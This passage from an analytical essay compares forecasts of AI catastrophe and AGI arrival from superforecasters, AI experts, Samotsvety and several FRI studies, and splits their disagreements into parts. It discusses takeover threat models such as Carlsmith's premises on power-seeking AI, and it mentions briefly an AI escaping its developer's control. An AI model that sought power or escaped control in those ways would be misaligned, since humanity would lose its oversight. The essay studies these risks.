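Some of the delay could also reflect disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Even when both groups assumed that AGI would come by 2070, the AI experts may have pictured an earlier arrival than the superforecasters did. AGI that arrives in 2040 has about twice as long to cause extinction before 2100 as AGI that arrives in 2069. If this difference explained all of the delay, disagreement about arrival would account for about 60% of the gap instead of a fifth. That is an extreme case, because the groups' median dates for the four tests were only 14 years apart, while the superforecasters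 put most of the danger more than 30 years after AGI's arrival.

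## Do other groups of superforecasters show the same pattern?

Other skilled forecasters didn't all share the XPT superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk. In 2022 and 2023, a panel of superforecasters reviewed a well-known argument for AI risk. They thought catastrophe unlikely, even though they were more confident than the argument's author that dangerous AI would be feasible. But Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records of accuracy, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. (All products, ratios and splits in this section are own calculations from published figures.)

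### Six steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the case for AI risk into six premises about the years up to 2070. Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy at the time. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that makes plans and understands what it would gain from having power over people.
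2. There are strong incentives to build and use such AI.
3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build a version that would, but that still looks attractive to use.
4. Some of the AI that people deploy does seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

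Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a company that organizes forecasts by superforecasters, $231,000 for a review of the report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters gave their own probabilities without consulting one another. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other, other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could make a final update in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gives the final medians. The last column splits the gap by the log-ratio method:

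| Premise | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is feasible | 80% | 65% | −6% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 90% | 80% | −4% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 58% | 40% | −12% |
| 4. Deployed AI seeks power and does great damage | 25% | 65% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 27% |
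| All six multiplied | 0.2% | 5.1% | 100% |

Disagreement about whether such AI will be feasible explains none of the gap, since the superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did. Premise 1 covers only feasibility, but arrival's share of the gap is still negative, at −10%, when the incentives in premise 2 are included.

The superforecasters put the chance that the first three premises are all true at 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. If those premises are true, Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. They disagreed most about whether people would lose control permanently after AI had already done great damage.

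Carlsmith regards premise 6 as largely a matter of philosophy or ethics, so he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Without premise 6, the gap is about whether humanity permanently loses power by 2070, which Carlsmith thought about ten times as likely as the superforecasters did. Premise 5 accounts for 89% of that gap.

### The steps don't add up neatly

When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters for the overall risk directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Dividing the direct estimates by the probabilities for premise 1 gives a risk, conditional on that premise, of 1.25% for the superforecasters and 7.7% for Carlsmith. Disagreement about arrival accounts for −13% of this smaller gap on the log-ratio method and −17% on the symmetric one.

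The medians of six questions needn't multiply to the median for the overall risk, but some reviewers also contradicted themselves. In the individual answers that Carlsmith published, one reviewer's probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.007%, yet the same person put the overall risk at 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, compared with a direct estimate of 15%. Good Judgment had asked reviewers about this problem, often called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people estimating a long chain of steps can end up too low if they forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened.

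Between September 2022 and May 2023, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median direct estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. The exact shares for the later premises are therefore not very reliable. The result for premise 1 is more reliable, because its share was −2% in the first round and −6% in the last.

The table also uses estimates that Carlsmith had already abandoned. By May 2022, Carlsmith put the overall risk above 10%. Being certain of premise 1 would have raised the original 5% only to about 8%, so Carlsmith must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises.

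### Did the superforecasters who expected AI also fear it?

Unlike the medians from the XPT's post-tournament survey, the individual answers show how each reviewer's estimate for premise 1 compares with their estimate of the overall risk. In September 2022, seven of the 21 reviewers put premise 1 at 35% or less, and all seven put the overall risk at 0.5% or less. The other 14 put premise 1 at 60% or more. Eight of them still put the overall risk below 1%, five put it at 5% or more, and one gave two incompatible answers.

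These superforecasters tended to give low estimates of the risk if they doubted that such AI was feasible, but those who expected it did not reliably give high ones. Nine reviewers gave premise 1 a probability of at least 80%. Eight of them gave a single figure for the overall risk, and their figures ranged from 0.000009% to 15%. Disagreement about feasibility can explain almost none of that range.

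The ten reviewers Carlsmith lists as AI experts weren't more worried about the overall risk either. Their median for premise 1 was 75%, compared with 60% for the other 11, but their median for the overall risk was 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for the eight non-experts who gave a single figure. With groups this small, the difference in overall risk could easily be chance.

### The same panel's forecasts for AGI

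Good Judgment also asked when AGI would arrive. In May 2023, the panel's median probabilities of AGI arriving were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, the panel gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200.

These questions closely match ones that Beckstead had published in September 2022 for a prize competition at the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that started the review before it collapsed. Nick Beckstead's definition of AGI was nearly the same as in the XPT's post-tournament survey. If Good Judgment's panel used it too, which seems likely, four sets of forecasts can be compared:

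| Forecaster | AGI by 2070 | Risk if AGI arrives by 2070 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, winter 2022–23 | 13% | 3% | 0.39% |
| XPT AI experts, winter 2022–23 | 20% | 7% | 1.4% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters, May 2023 | 40% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Beckstead, September 2022 | about 41% | 15% | 6% |

The first three rows give the risk by 2200, while Beckstead set no deadline. Beckstead gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and 60% by 2100, but no figure for 2070. The 41% for 2070 comes from Beckstead's description of the years between 2043 and 2100, in which the yearly chance of AGI falls steadily until it is half as high at the end of the century as at the start.

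Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 three times the probability that the XPT's superforecasters did, and twice the probability that the XPT's AI experts did. Their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives was close to the experts'. This may be partly because Good Judgment asked about a wider set of outcomes than extinction, though that can't explain the higher probability of AGI.

Disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive therefore explains most of the gap between the two groups of superforecasters (62% by the log-ratio method and 60% by the symmetric one). Timing may account for some of the gap, because the XPT survey closed in February 2023, before GPT-4 came out, and Good Judgment's panel made its final update in May. The panel had also discussed a long report on the subject, whereas one XPT participant, commenting on Carlsmith's write-up, recalled barely any arguing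 in their part of the tournament.

Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive explains only about 4% of the gap between Good Judgment's panel and Beckstead. They gave identical probabilities for AGI by 2100, so they disagreed almost entirely about how dangerous it would be.

The panel gave an 80% chance that the AI in Carlsmith's first premise would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ enough for the two forecasts to be consistent, but doubts that they differ enough to justify such a large gap.

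### Samotsvety's forecasts

Samotsvety's founders met on a forecasting platform and invited others with strong records. A few members are also superforecasters. Samotsvety (2022) published forecasts from 11 members that September, with a separate figure for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining:

| Forecast, September 2022 | All 11 | The five | Range of the 11 |
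|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |

The group figures are not medians. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers, converted the rest to odds and took their geometric mean.

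In January 2023, eight Samotsvety members again forecast when AGI would arrive. Samotsvety (2023) gives average probabilities of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. This time AGI meant a system that could match a person with excellent general knowledge and access to experts in a Turing test where judges try hard to unmask it. Samotsvety told members to follow the spirit of this definition, because judges might still identify an AI long after it had become enormously capable.

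Dividing the 25% chance of takeover by the 81% chance of AGI gives about a 31% chance of takeover if AGI arrives. This is rough because the takeover forecast assumes that no other catastrophe comes first, and the January 2023 AGI forecast doesn't. The September 2022 forecast of transformative AI, also 81%, is a better match because it makes the same assumption. But a takeover might not involve extinction, so the 31% isn't directly comparable to the XPT's 1% and 6%.

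Samotsvety also asked for a conditional risk directly. The answer, 38%, is higher than 31%, perhaps because the question covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse by people.

That 38% is more than six times the 6% from Good Judgment's panel, on a similar question with nearly the same definition of AGI. The two groups were much closer on whether AGI will arrive by 2100, which Samotsvety put at 73% and Good Judgment's panel at 60%. That difference explains about 10% of the gap in their overall risk estimates. For arrival by about 2043, the forecasts were 32% and 12%, and using those instead raises the share to 35%. With either date, most of the gap comes from disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived.

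### Why skilled forecasters disagreed

Members of both groups were chosen largely for their accurate forecasts, and most members of each had engaged with Carlsmith's report. Samotsvety's members had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. According to Samotsvety, almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. Only five of Good Judgment's 21 reviewers gave existential catastrophe a probability that high. So forecasting skill and exposure to the same argument were not enough to produce agreement.

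Selection probably explains part of the difference. Samotsvety had added some members through social connections, which brought in more people from effective altruism. The five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in that movement gave AGI by 2100 a slightly higher probability than the whole group did, but they put the risk if it arrived at 23%, compared with 38% for the whole group. Involvement in effective altruism was therefore associated with higher estimates of the danger from AGI, but not with greater confidence that it would arrive.

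This can't be the whole explanation, because 23% is still nearly four times the figure from Good Judgment's panel. On a logarithmic scale, replacing the whole group with the five removes about a quarter of the gap in conditional risk. Even that estimate is fragile, because each figure for the five comes from very few people, and from only three if Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers here too.

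Time spent on the subject may also be a cause, but the evidence is weak. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration barely changed their estimates after studying the subject at length. People who find AI risk convincing may choose to spend more time on it, and Samotsvety warned that members who thought AI was important might have been more likely to take part in its forecasts.

Experience with AI systems may have had more effect on expectations about AGI's arrival. In September 2022, Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years. Four months later, its members' dates for a 50% chance of AGI averaged 2041. Samotsvety attributed the change partly to having spent more time thinking and partly to having used the latest systems, though the definition of AGI had also changed.

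### How much weight each group deserves

The Samotsvety co-founder who wrote up the 2022 forecasts ranked sources by how much weight to give them. Individuals with good judgment who had spent a very long time on AI risk, such as Carlsmith and Cotra, ranked first, followed by Samotsvety, superforecasters as a whole, and AI experts who had not spent much time forecasting the risk. The co-founder admitted possible bias in ranking Samotsvety above superforecasters and was least sure where the AI experts belonged.

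The argument for trusting Samotsvety is that its members had good forecasting records and knew the subject unusually well. About five also had some expertise in AI. But Samotsvety says its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within a year. Its members' estimates of takeover by 2100 also ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so the 25% does not reflect a consensus.

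Good Judgment's panel was larger and less closely tied to people who already worried about AI. Many reviewers also let Good Judgment publish their reasoning, so readers can evaluate it. Carlsmith read it and was mostly unpersuaded, partly because superforecasters have less of a track record on long-range questions, but became somewhat less confident in the original estimates. The XPT had far more superforecasters than either group had members, but they had much less time for each argument.

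Neither Samotsvety nor Good Judgment's panel has a track record on questions about what happens after AGI arrives, so their past accuracy gives little reason to favor either Samotsvety's 38% or the panel's 6%.

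## Do forecasters who assume the same AI progress agree on what follows?

In two studies, FRI asked forecasters to assume a stated amount of AI progress and then predict its effects. A small pilot in 2025 found that superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely about the effects on society. In a larger study of the US economy, published in 2026, forecasters disagreed far more about what AI would do to economic growth than about how fast AI would improve. Neither study asked about extinction, and in both some disagreement about AI progress may remain hidden among the forecasts of its effects. (Ratios, splits between groups and illustrative figures in this section are own calculations from published figures.)

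### If AI speeds up AI research

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, ran the pilot with FRI and published the results in August 2025. Eight AI experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, and how likely certain extreme events were if it did.

METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a developer trains a new model with twice the computing power of an old one, using algorithms that need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken four times the old model's computing power. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of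 2018 to the start of 2024.

The forecasters gave one probability for this outright and another on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month:

| Median probability of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms people on month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

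The assumption shrank the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. They seem to have doubted that progress would accelerate mainly because they doubted that AI would soon be able to do such research. The experts may have barely changed their forecasts because they already expected AI to have this ability.

Other assumptions narrowed the gap between the groups less. Many participants already expected AI to beat people by 2027 at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a person about a day, so that assumption gave them little new information. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

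### Extreme events after an acceleration

The groups were much further apart on what would happen to society. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling within a year, world energy consumption halving within a year, and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The median superforecaster gave each event less than a 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each one more than 18%.

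Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR reports that the relative increases were similar, so the ratio between their estimates stayed about the same and the gap in percentage points grew. For example, if the assumption doubled both groups' estimates, 0.5% would become 1% and 18% would become 36%.

Disagreement about the acceleration itself can explain only a limited part of the gap. Suppose the experts put an event at exactly 18% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. The three-part split used for the post-tournament survey, which includes the risk if the acceleration doesn't happen, then gives these shares:

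| Factor by which acceleration raises both groups' estimates | Share of the gap due to disagreement about acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 32% |

The highest possible factor with these numbers is five, which would mean that the experts put the event at 90% if progress accelerated and at zero if it didn't.

However, the participants disagreed about what a threefold acceleration meant. The experts generally took it to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy consumption massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI, so some of the remaining disagreement was still about arrival. But the superforecasters also doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing technical and physical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene.

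The events are also poor stand-ins for extinction. METR chose a doubling of energy consumption as a sign of extremely rapid growth, which could be good for people. A forecaster might rule out such a doubling because power stations take years to build, and still think that AI is very dangerous. A disaster on the scale of COVID-19 would fall far short of the XPT's definition of a catastrophe, which requires the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity.

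With so few participants, a few different answers could have substantially changed any of these medians. The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, and on several questions the participants differed by several orders of magnitude. METR invited the experts for their technical research in AI or their experience forecasting its progress, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. METR warns that they don't represent AI experts in general and treats the results as suggestive.

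### Three scenarios for 2030

The economic study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), had a much larger sample. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average.

Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios describing AI at the end of 2030:

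- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all the programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

The scenarios counted AI as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today. They described what AI could do, not how widely businesses used it, and respondents were reminded that regulation or practical difficulties could delay its use.

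AI experts and superforecasters had fairly similar expectations about AI progress. On average, experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, and superforecasters 55%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

Respondents also forecast US economic growth, both on their actual expectations and on the assumption that each scenario had come true. In this table, growth in 2030 and 2050 means the average annual rate over the preceding five years:

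| Median growth forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, actual expectations | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2030, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2050, actual expectations | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2050, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

The median superforecaster and the median AI expert agreed on the risk of extinction by 2030, even when they assumed rapid AI progress. For 2050, assuming rapid progress widened the gap between their forecasts from 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

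### Splitting the gap on growth in 2050

Kitagawa's method can split the 2050 gap between superforecasters and AI experts, using each group's median probabilities for the scenarios and its median growth forecasts within them:

| Scenario in 2030 | Probability, superforecasters | Probability, AI experts | Growth in 2050, superforecasters | Growth in 2050, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40.5% | 30% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
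| Moderate | 46% | 50% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Rapid | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 5.3% |

Scaling each group's scenario probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging over the scenarios gives expected growth of 2.6% for the superforecasters and 3.8% for the AI experts. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 14% of this gap, and disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for the other 86%. This split is a rough estimate because the gap is more than twice the 0.5-point gap between the groups' direct forecasts.

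A bigger problem is that the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two people who assume moderate progress by then may disagree about whether AI will surpass people in 2035 or 2070. That is a disagreement about arrival, but the split counts it as one about growth. The slow and moderate scenarios account for 72 of the 86 points, so if all the disagreement within them were about later arrival, arrival would explain 86% of the gap instead of 14%.

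The top of that range is unlikely. In the rapid scenario, AI has surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, but AI experts still expected 1.3 points more growth in 2050 than superforecasters did. This gap is almost as large as the 1.4-point gap in the moderate scenario, so the groups must disagree about more than the arrival date.

### How the variance decomposition works

Karger and colleagues also had each respondent's individual answers, which allowed them to study disagreement within the groups. They used the law of total variance. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, as the average squared distance from the mean. If the numbers fall into groups, the law gives:

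total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the groups' averages

For example, pupils' heights in a school vary because pupils in the same class differ and because some classes are taller on average than others.

In the economic study, the numbers are possible growth rates. Imagine choosing a scenario at random according to the respondents' average probabilities, then choosing a forecaster, and then drawing a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario. A forecaster who thinks a scenario likely has a higher chance of being the one chosen for it. Applying the law to scenarios and then to forecasters splits the variance of the resulting growth rates into four parts:

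- **Own uncertainty within a scenario:** how unsure each forecaster is about growth in a given scenario.
- **Disagreement within a scenario:** how much forecasters' expected growth rates differ in the same scenario.
- **Own uncertainty about the scenario:** how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will happen, and how much it matters for growth.
- **Disagreement about the scenario:** how much forecasters' probabilities for the scenarios differ, and how much this matters for growth.

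The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one, because the survey asked for a range of possible growth rates only for the rapid scenario and for respondents' actual expectations. If p is a forecaster's probability of the rapid scenario, and D is the difference between average growth in the rapid scenario and in the combined one, the last two parts are:

own uncertainty about the scenario = average of p × (1 − p), multiplied by D²

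disagreement about the scenario = variance of p, multiplied by D²

The study illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. The standard deviation, in brackets, is the square root of the variance:

| Forecaster | Probability of rapid scenario | Growth if rapid | Growth if slow or moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% (0.9) | 2% (0.6) |
| B | 10% | 6% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

The average probability of the rapid scenario is 25%. A thinks it four times as likely as B does, so A's forecast gets four-fifths of the weight in that scenario, and average growth there is 7.6%. In the combined scenario A gets two-fifths of the weight, and average growth is 2.24%. D is therefore 5.36 points, and D² is 28.73. The four parts are:

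own uncertainty within a scenario = 25% × 0.9² + 75% × 0.6² = 0.47

disagreement within a scenario = 25% × 0.64 + 75% × 0.038 = 0.19

own uncertainty about the scenario = 0.165 × 28.73 = 4.74

disagreement about the scenario = 0.0225 × 28.73 = 0.65

In the second line, 0.64 and 0.038 are the weighted variances of A's and B's expected growth rates in each scenario. The 0.165 is the average of 40% × 60% and 10% × 90%, and the 0.0225 is the variance of 40% and 10%.

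The total variance is 6.05, and the four parts make up about 8%, 3%, 78% and 11% of it. Most of the variance is the forecasters' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Disagreement about AI progress makes up 77% of the variance due to disagreement. Kitagawa's method attributes 88% of the gap between A's and B's expected growth to disagreement about AI progress. The two shares differ because A expects more growth than B in the rapid scenario but less in the other. These differences partly cancel in the gap, but both add to the variance.

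### What the study found

The real forecasts gave almost the opposite result. These are the shares for growth in 2030, where "all experts" means the economists and AI experts together:

| Part of the variance | Economists | All experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 79.1% | 83.1% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.1% | 5.6% |
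| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Among all experts, disagreement about growth within a scenario was almost 40 times as large as disagreement about which scenario would happen. Among superforecasters it was more than 20 times as large. Disagreement about AI progress therefore made up about 2.5% of all disagreement among the experts and about 4% among the superforecasters.

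In the economists' column, the two parts that concern the choice of scenario add up to 5.2%, but 4.9 of those 5.2 points come from individual economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, rather than disagreement between them. An economist who gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance adds to this part even if everyone else gives it 14% too.

Forecasters' own uncertainty makes up most of the variance partly because growth over a few years is hard to predict, whatever AI can do. On other subjects, it makes up a smaller share. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is FRI's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the survey's questions, experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each accounted for about half of the variation.

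### Why disagreement about AI progress mattered so little

Economists disagreed about how likely rapid progress was, with the middle half of their answers running from about 7% to 20%. But the published variances imply that they expected only about one percentage point more growth in the rapid scenario than in the slower ones. Raising someone's probability of rapid progress by 8 points, a typical difference between economists, would therefore raise their expected growth by only 0.08 points. That is much less than the disagreement within a scenario, where their growth forecasts typically differed from the average by about 0.6 points.

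All else equal, disagreement about AI progress would have mattered as much as disagreement about its effects only if respondents had expected the rapid scenario to add about seven percentage points to growth. So the result depends on their belief that even AI that surpassed people at most tasks would affect growth only modestly. The economists' reasons included slow adoption by businesses, shortages of energy and chips, and an aging population.

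Karger and colleagues present their result as evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 claim that forecasters disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. If he is right, economists who predict small gains and those who predict explosive growth may largely agree on the economics but have different AI systems in mind.

The study is good evidence against this for the people it surveyed, but it may have missed many of those Cunningham had in mind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme expectations of rapid progress. They also capped growth at 10% a year when pooling the forecasts, although some AI experts expected much more. The survey also prominently displayed historical data, which may have pulled forecasts towards past growth rates.

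### Does later arrival explain the disagreement?

The individual answers provide another check on whether people who seem to disagree about AI's effects are really disagreeing about when it will arrive. If that were the main reason their forecasts for 2050 differ, they should disagree less in the rapid scenario, where very capable AI exists by 2030. They disagreed more:

| Standard deviation of forecasters' expected growth in 2050 | Rapid scenario | Slow or moderate scenario |
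|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| AI experts | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Superforecasters | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |

These figures are approximate. They come from dividing each scenario's contribution to the variance by its probability, using the median probability of rapid progress (15%) for AI experts instead of the average. In the slower scenarios, AI experts disagreed among themselves more than the other two groups did. Some of them may have expected very capable AI to arrive soon after 2030, which probably explains part of their disagreement. But it can't explain why all three groups disagreed most when they assumed that such AI had already arrived.

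Respondents might still have pictured different AI in the rapid scenario, ranging from progress that only just qualifies to AI far beyond the description. Karger and colleagues accept that this could make disagreement about AI progress look like disagreement about economics. They think the effect was small, because respondents seem, from their written reasons, to have read the scenarios in similar ways. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

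Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about progress. The middle half of economists' probabilities for the slow scenario ran from about 17% to 60%, much wider than the range for the rapid one. But their median forecast for growth in 2030 was only 0.6 points higher in the moderate scenario than in the slow one. Separating the two would probably raise the share of economists' disagreement that concerns AI progress from about 2% to about 10%.

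Some respondents' answers were impossible to split. Someone who gives rapid progress a high probability and expects it to change growth a lot should allow for a wide range of growth rates in their overall forecast. If the range is too narrow, the calculation gives a negative variance for the slower scenarios. For growth in 2030, Karger and colleagues had to leave out 22% of the AI experts' forecasts and 17% of the superforecasters'. People with unusual views about rapid progress may be overrepresented among those left out.

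### Growth is not extinction

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth but a weaker reason to expect safety, because a system that few businesses use could still help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control. The concerned camp in the 2023 collaboration saw nearly as much danger without explosive growth as with it, so its members might have agreed with the economists about growth and still thought extinction far more likely.

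Variance is also a poor measure of disagreement about very small probabilities. Suppose half of a group puts the chance of AI extinction at 0.38% and the other half at 3%, the medians from the XPT. Disagreement would account for only 1% of the variance in whether extinction happens, and the other 99% would count as the forecasters' own uncertainty, even though one half puts the chance about eight times as high as the other.

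The economic study therefore can't measure how much of the extinction gap comes from disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive. But it makes it less likely that the gap would disappear if everyone accepted the same description of future AI, because its respondents shared one and still disagreed about something as familiar as economic growth. LEAP has collected forecasts of catastrophe under different scenarios, which test the disagreement about danger more directly.

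## Did the gap close when superforecasters came to expect AI sooner?

By May 2026, superforecasters expected AGI at least as soon as AI experts did. FRI's summaries of its latest survey on AI catastrophe don't show whether the groups' estimates of the danger have also converged, because they give the experts' medians but not the superforecasters'. Unless most of the gap has already closed, though, disagreement about arrival can explain only a small part of what is left. (Ratios, splits and risks under changed assumptions in this section are own calculations from published figures.)

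### Superforecasters were further off on AI

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. For four results on AI tests, the Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
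| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

The experts thought each result between two and four times as likely as the superforecasters did. Advances in language models contributed to all four results, so together they favour the experts' view of AI progress by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that independent results would give. Even the experts gave the actual results a chance of only about one in four, so a superforecaster who copied their forecasts would still have expected slower progress than occurred.

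Results such as an Olympiad medal make AGI seem closer but provide little evidence about what would happen once it arrived. Fast progress could still raise the conditional risk indirectly, by giving people less time to prepare for AGI or by leaving more of the century for it to cause a disaster.

Superforecasters expected too much change on the climate questions. This is evidence against a general tendency to expect too little, which would have given them another reason to distrust their low estimates of the danger. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The experts expected more change on both questions and were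 further from the truth. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot to happen in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. This would be expected if those estimates depend mostly on how dangerous people think AGI would be, since the resolved questions didn't test that. But with only 38 questions, a weak correlation would be easy to miss.

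The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One of them, which also tests views on AI's arrival, is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Changing only the arrival forecast

Suppose the superforecasters had reacted to the news by raising their probability of AGI, while keeping the 1% chance of extinction by 2100 that they gave in the post-tournament survey if AGI arrives by 2070. Their risk of AI extinction would then be:

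risk = p × 1% + (1 − p) × 0.11%

The 0.11% is the risk without AGI by 2070 that their other answers imply. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 6% and 1%. The table shows what happens as the probability of AGI by 2070 rises:

| Probability of AGI by 2070 | Superforecasters' risk | Experts' risk | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own answers (13% and 20%) | 0.225% | 2% | 1.8 | 8.9 |
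| 20% for both | 0.29% | 2% | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| 100% for both | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |

If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' probability of AGI, their estimate of the risk would have risen from 0.225% to 0.29%, closing less than 4% of the gap. If they had become certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate would have risen to 1%, half of the experts' original 2%.

But the experts would have seen the same news. If both groups had become certain that AGI would arrive, the experts' estimate would have risen to 6%, and the gap in percentage points would have been almost three times as wide as before. The ratio between the two estimates would still have fallen, because the groups would no longer have disagreed about arrival.

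The 1% could be too high or too low for this purpose. If superforecasters included extinction from other causes in it, certainty that AGI would arrive might raise their estimate of AI extinction to only about 0.4%. But they gave the 1% assuming that AGI would arrive sometime before 2070, and someone who learned that it was coming in 2030 might reasonably give a higher figure.

### By 2026, the groups agreed about AGI

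In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as paying people to do the same work. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians, along with forecasts for METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success:

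| Forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI can do eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest software task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

On all three questions about timing, the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts.

The median years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80% likely. The typical expert therefore gave AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. On the same condition, the experts put a 75% chance on AGI by 2065, which makes the overall chance by then about 60%.

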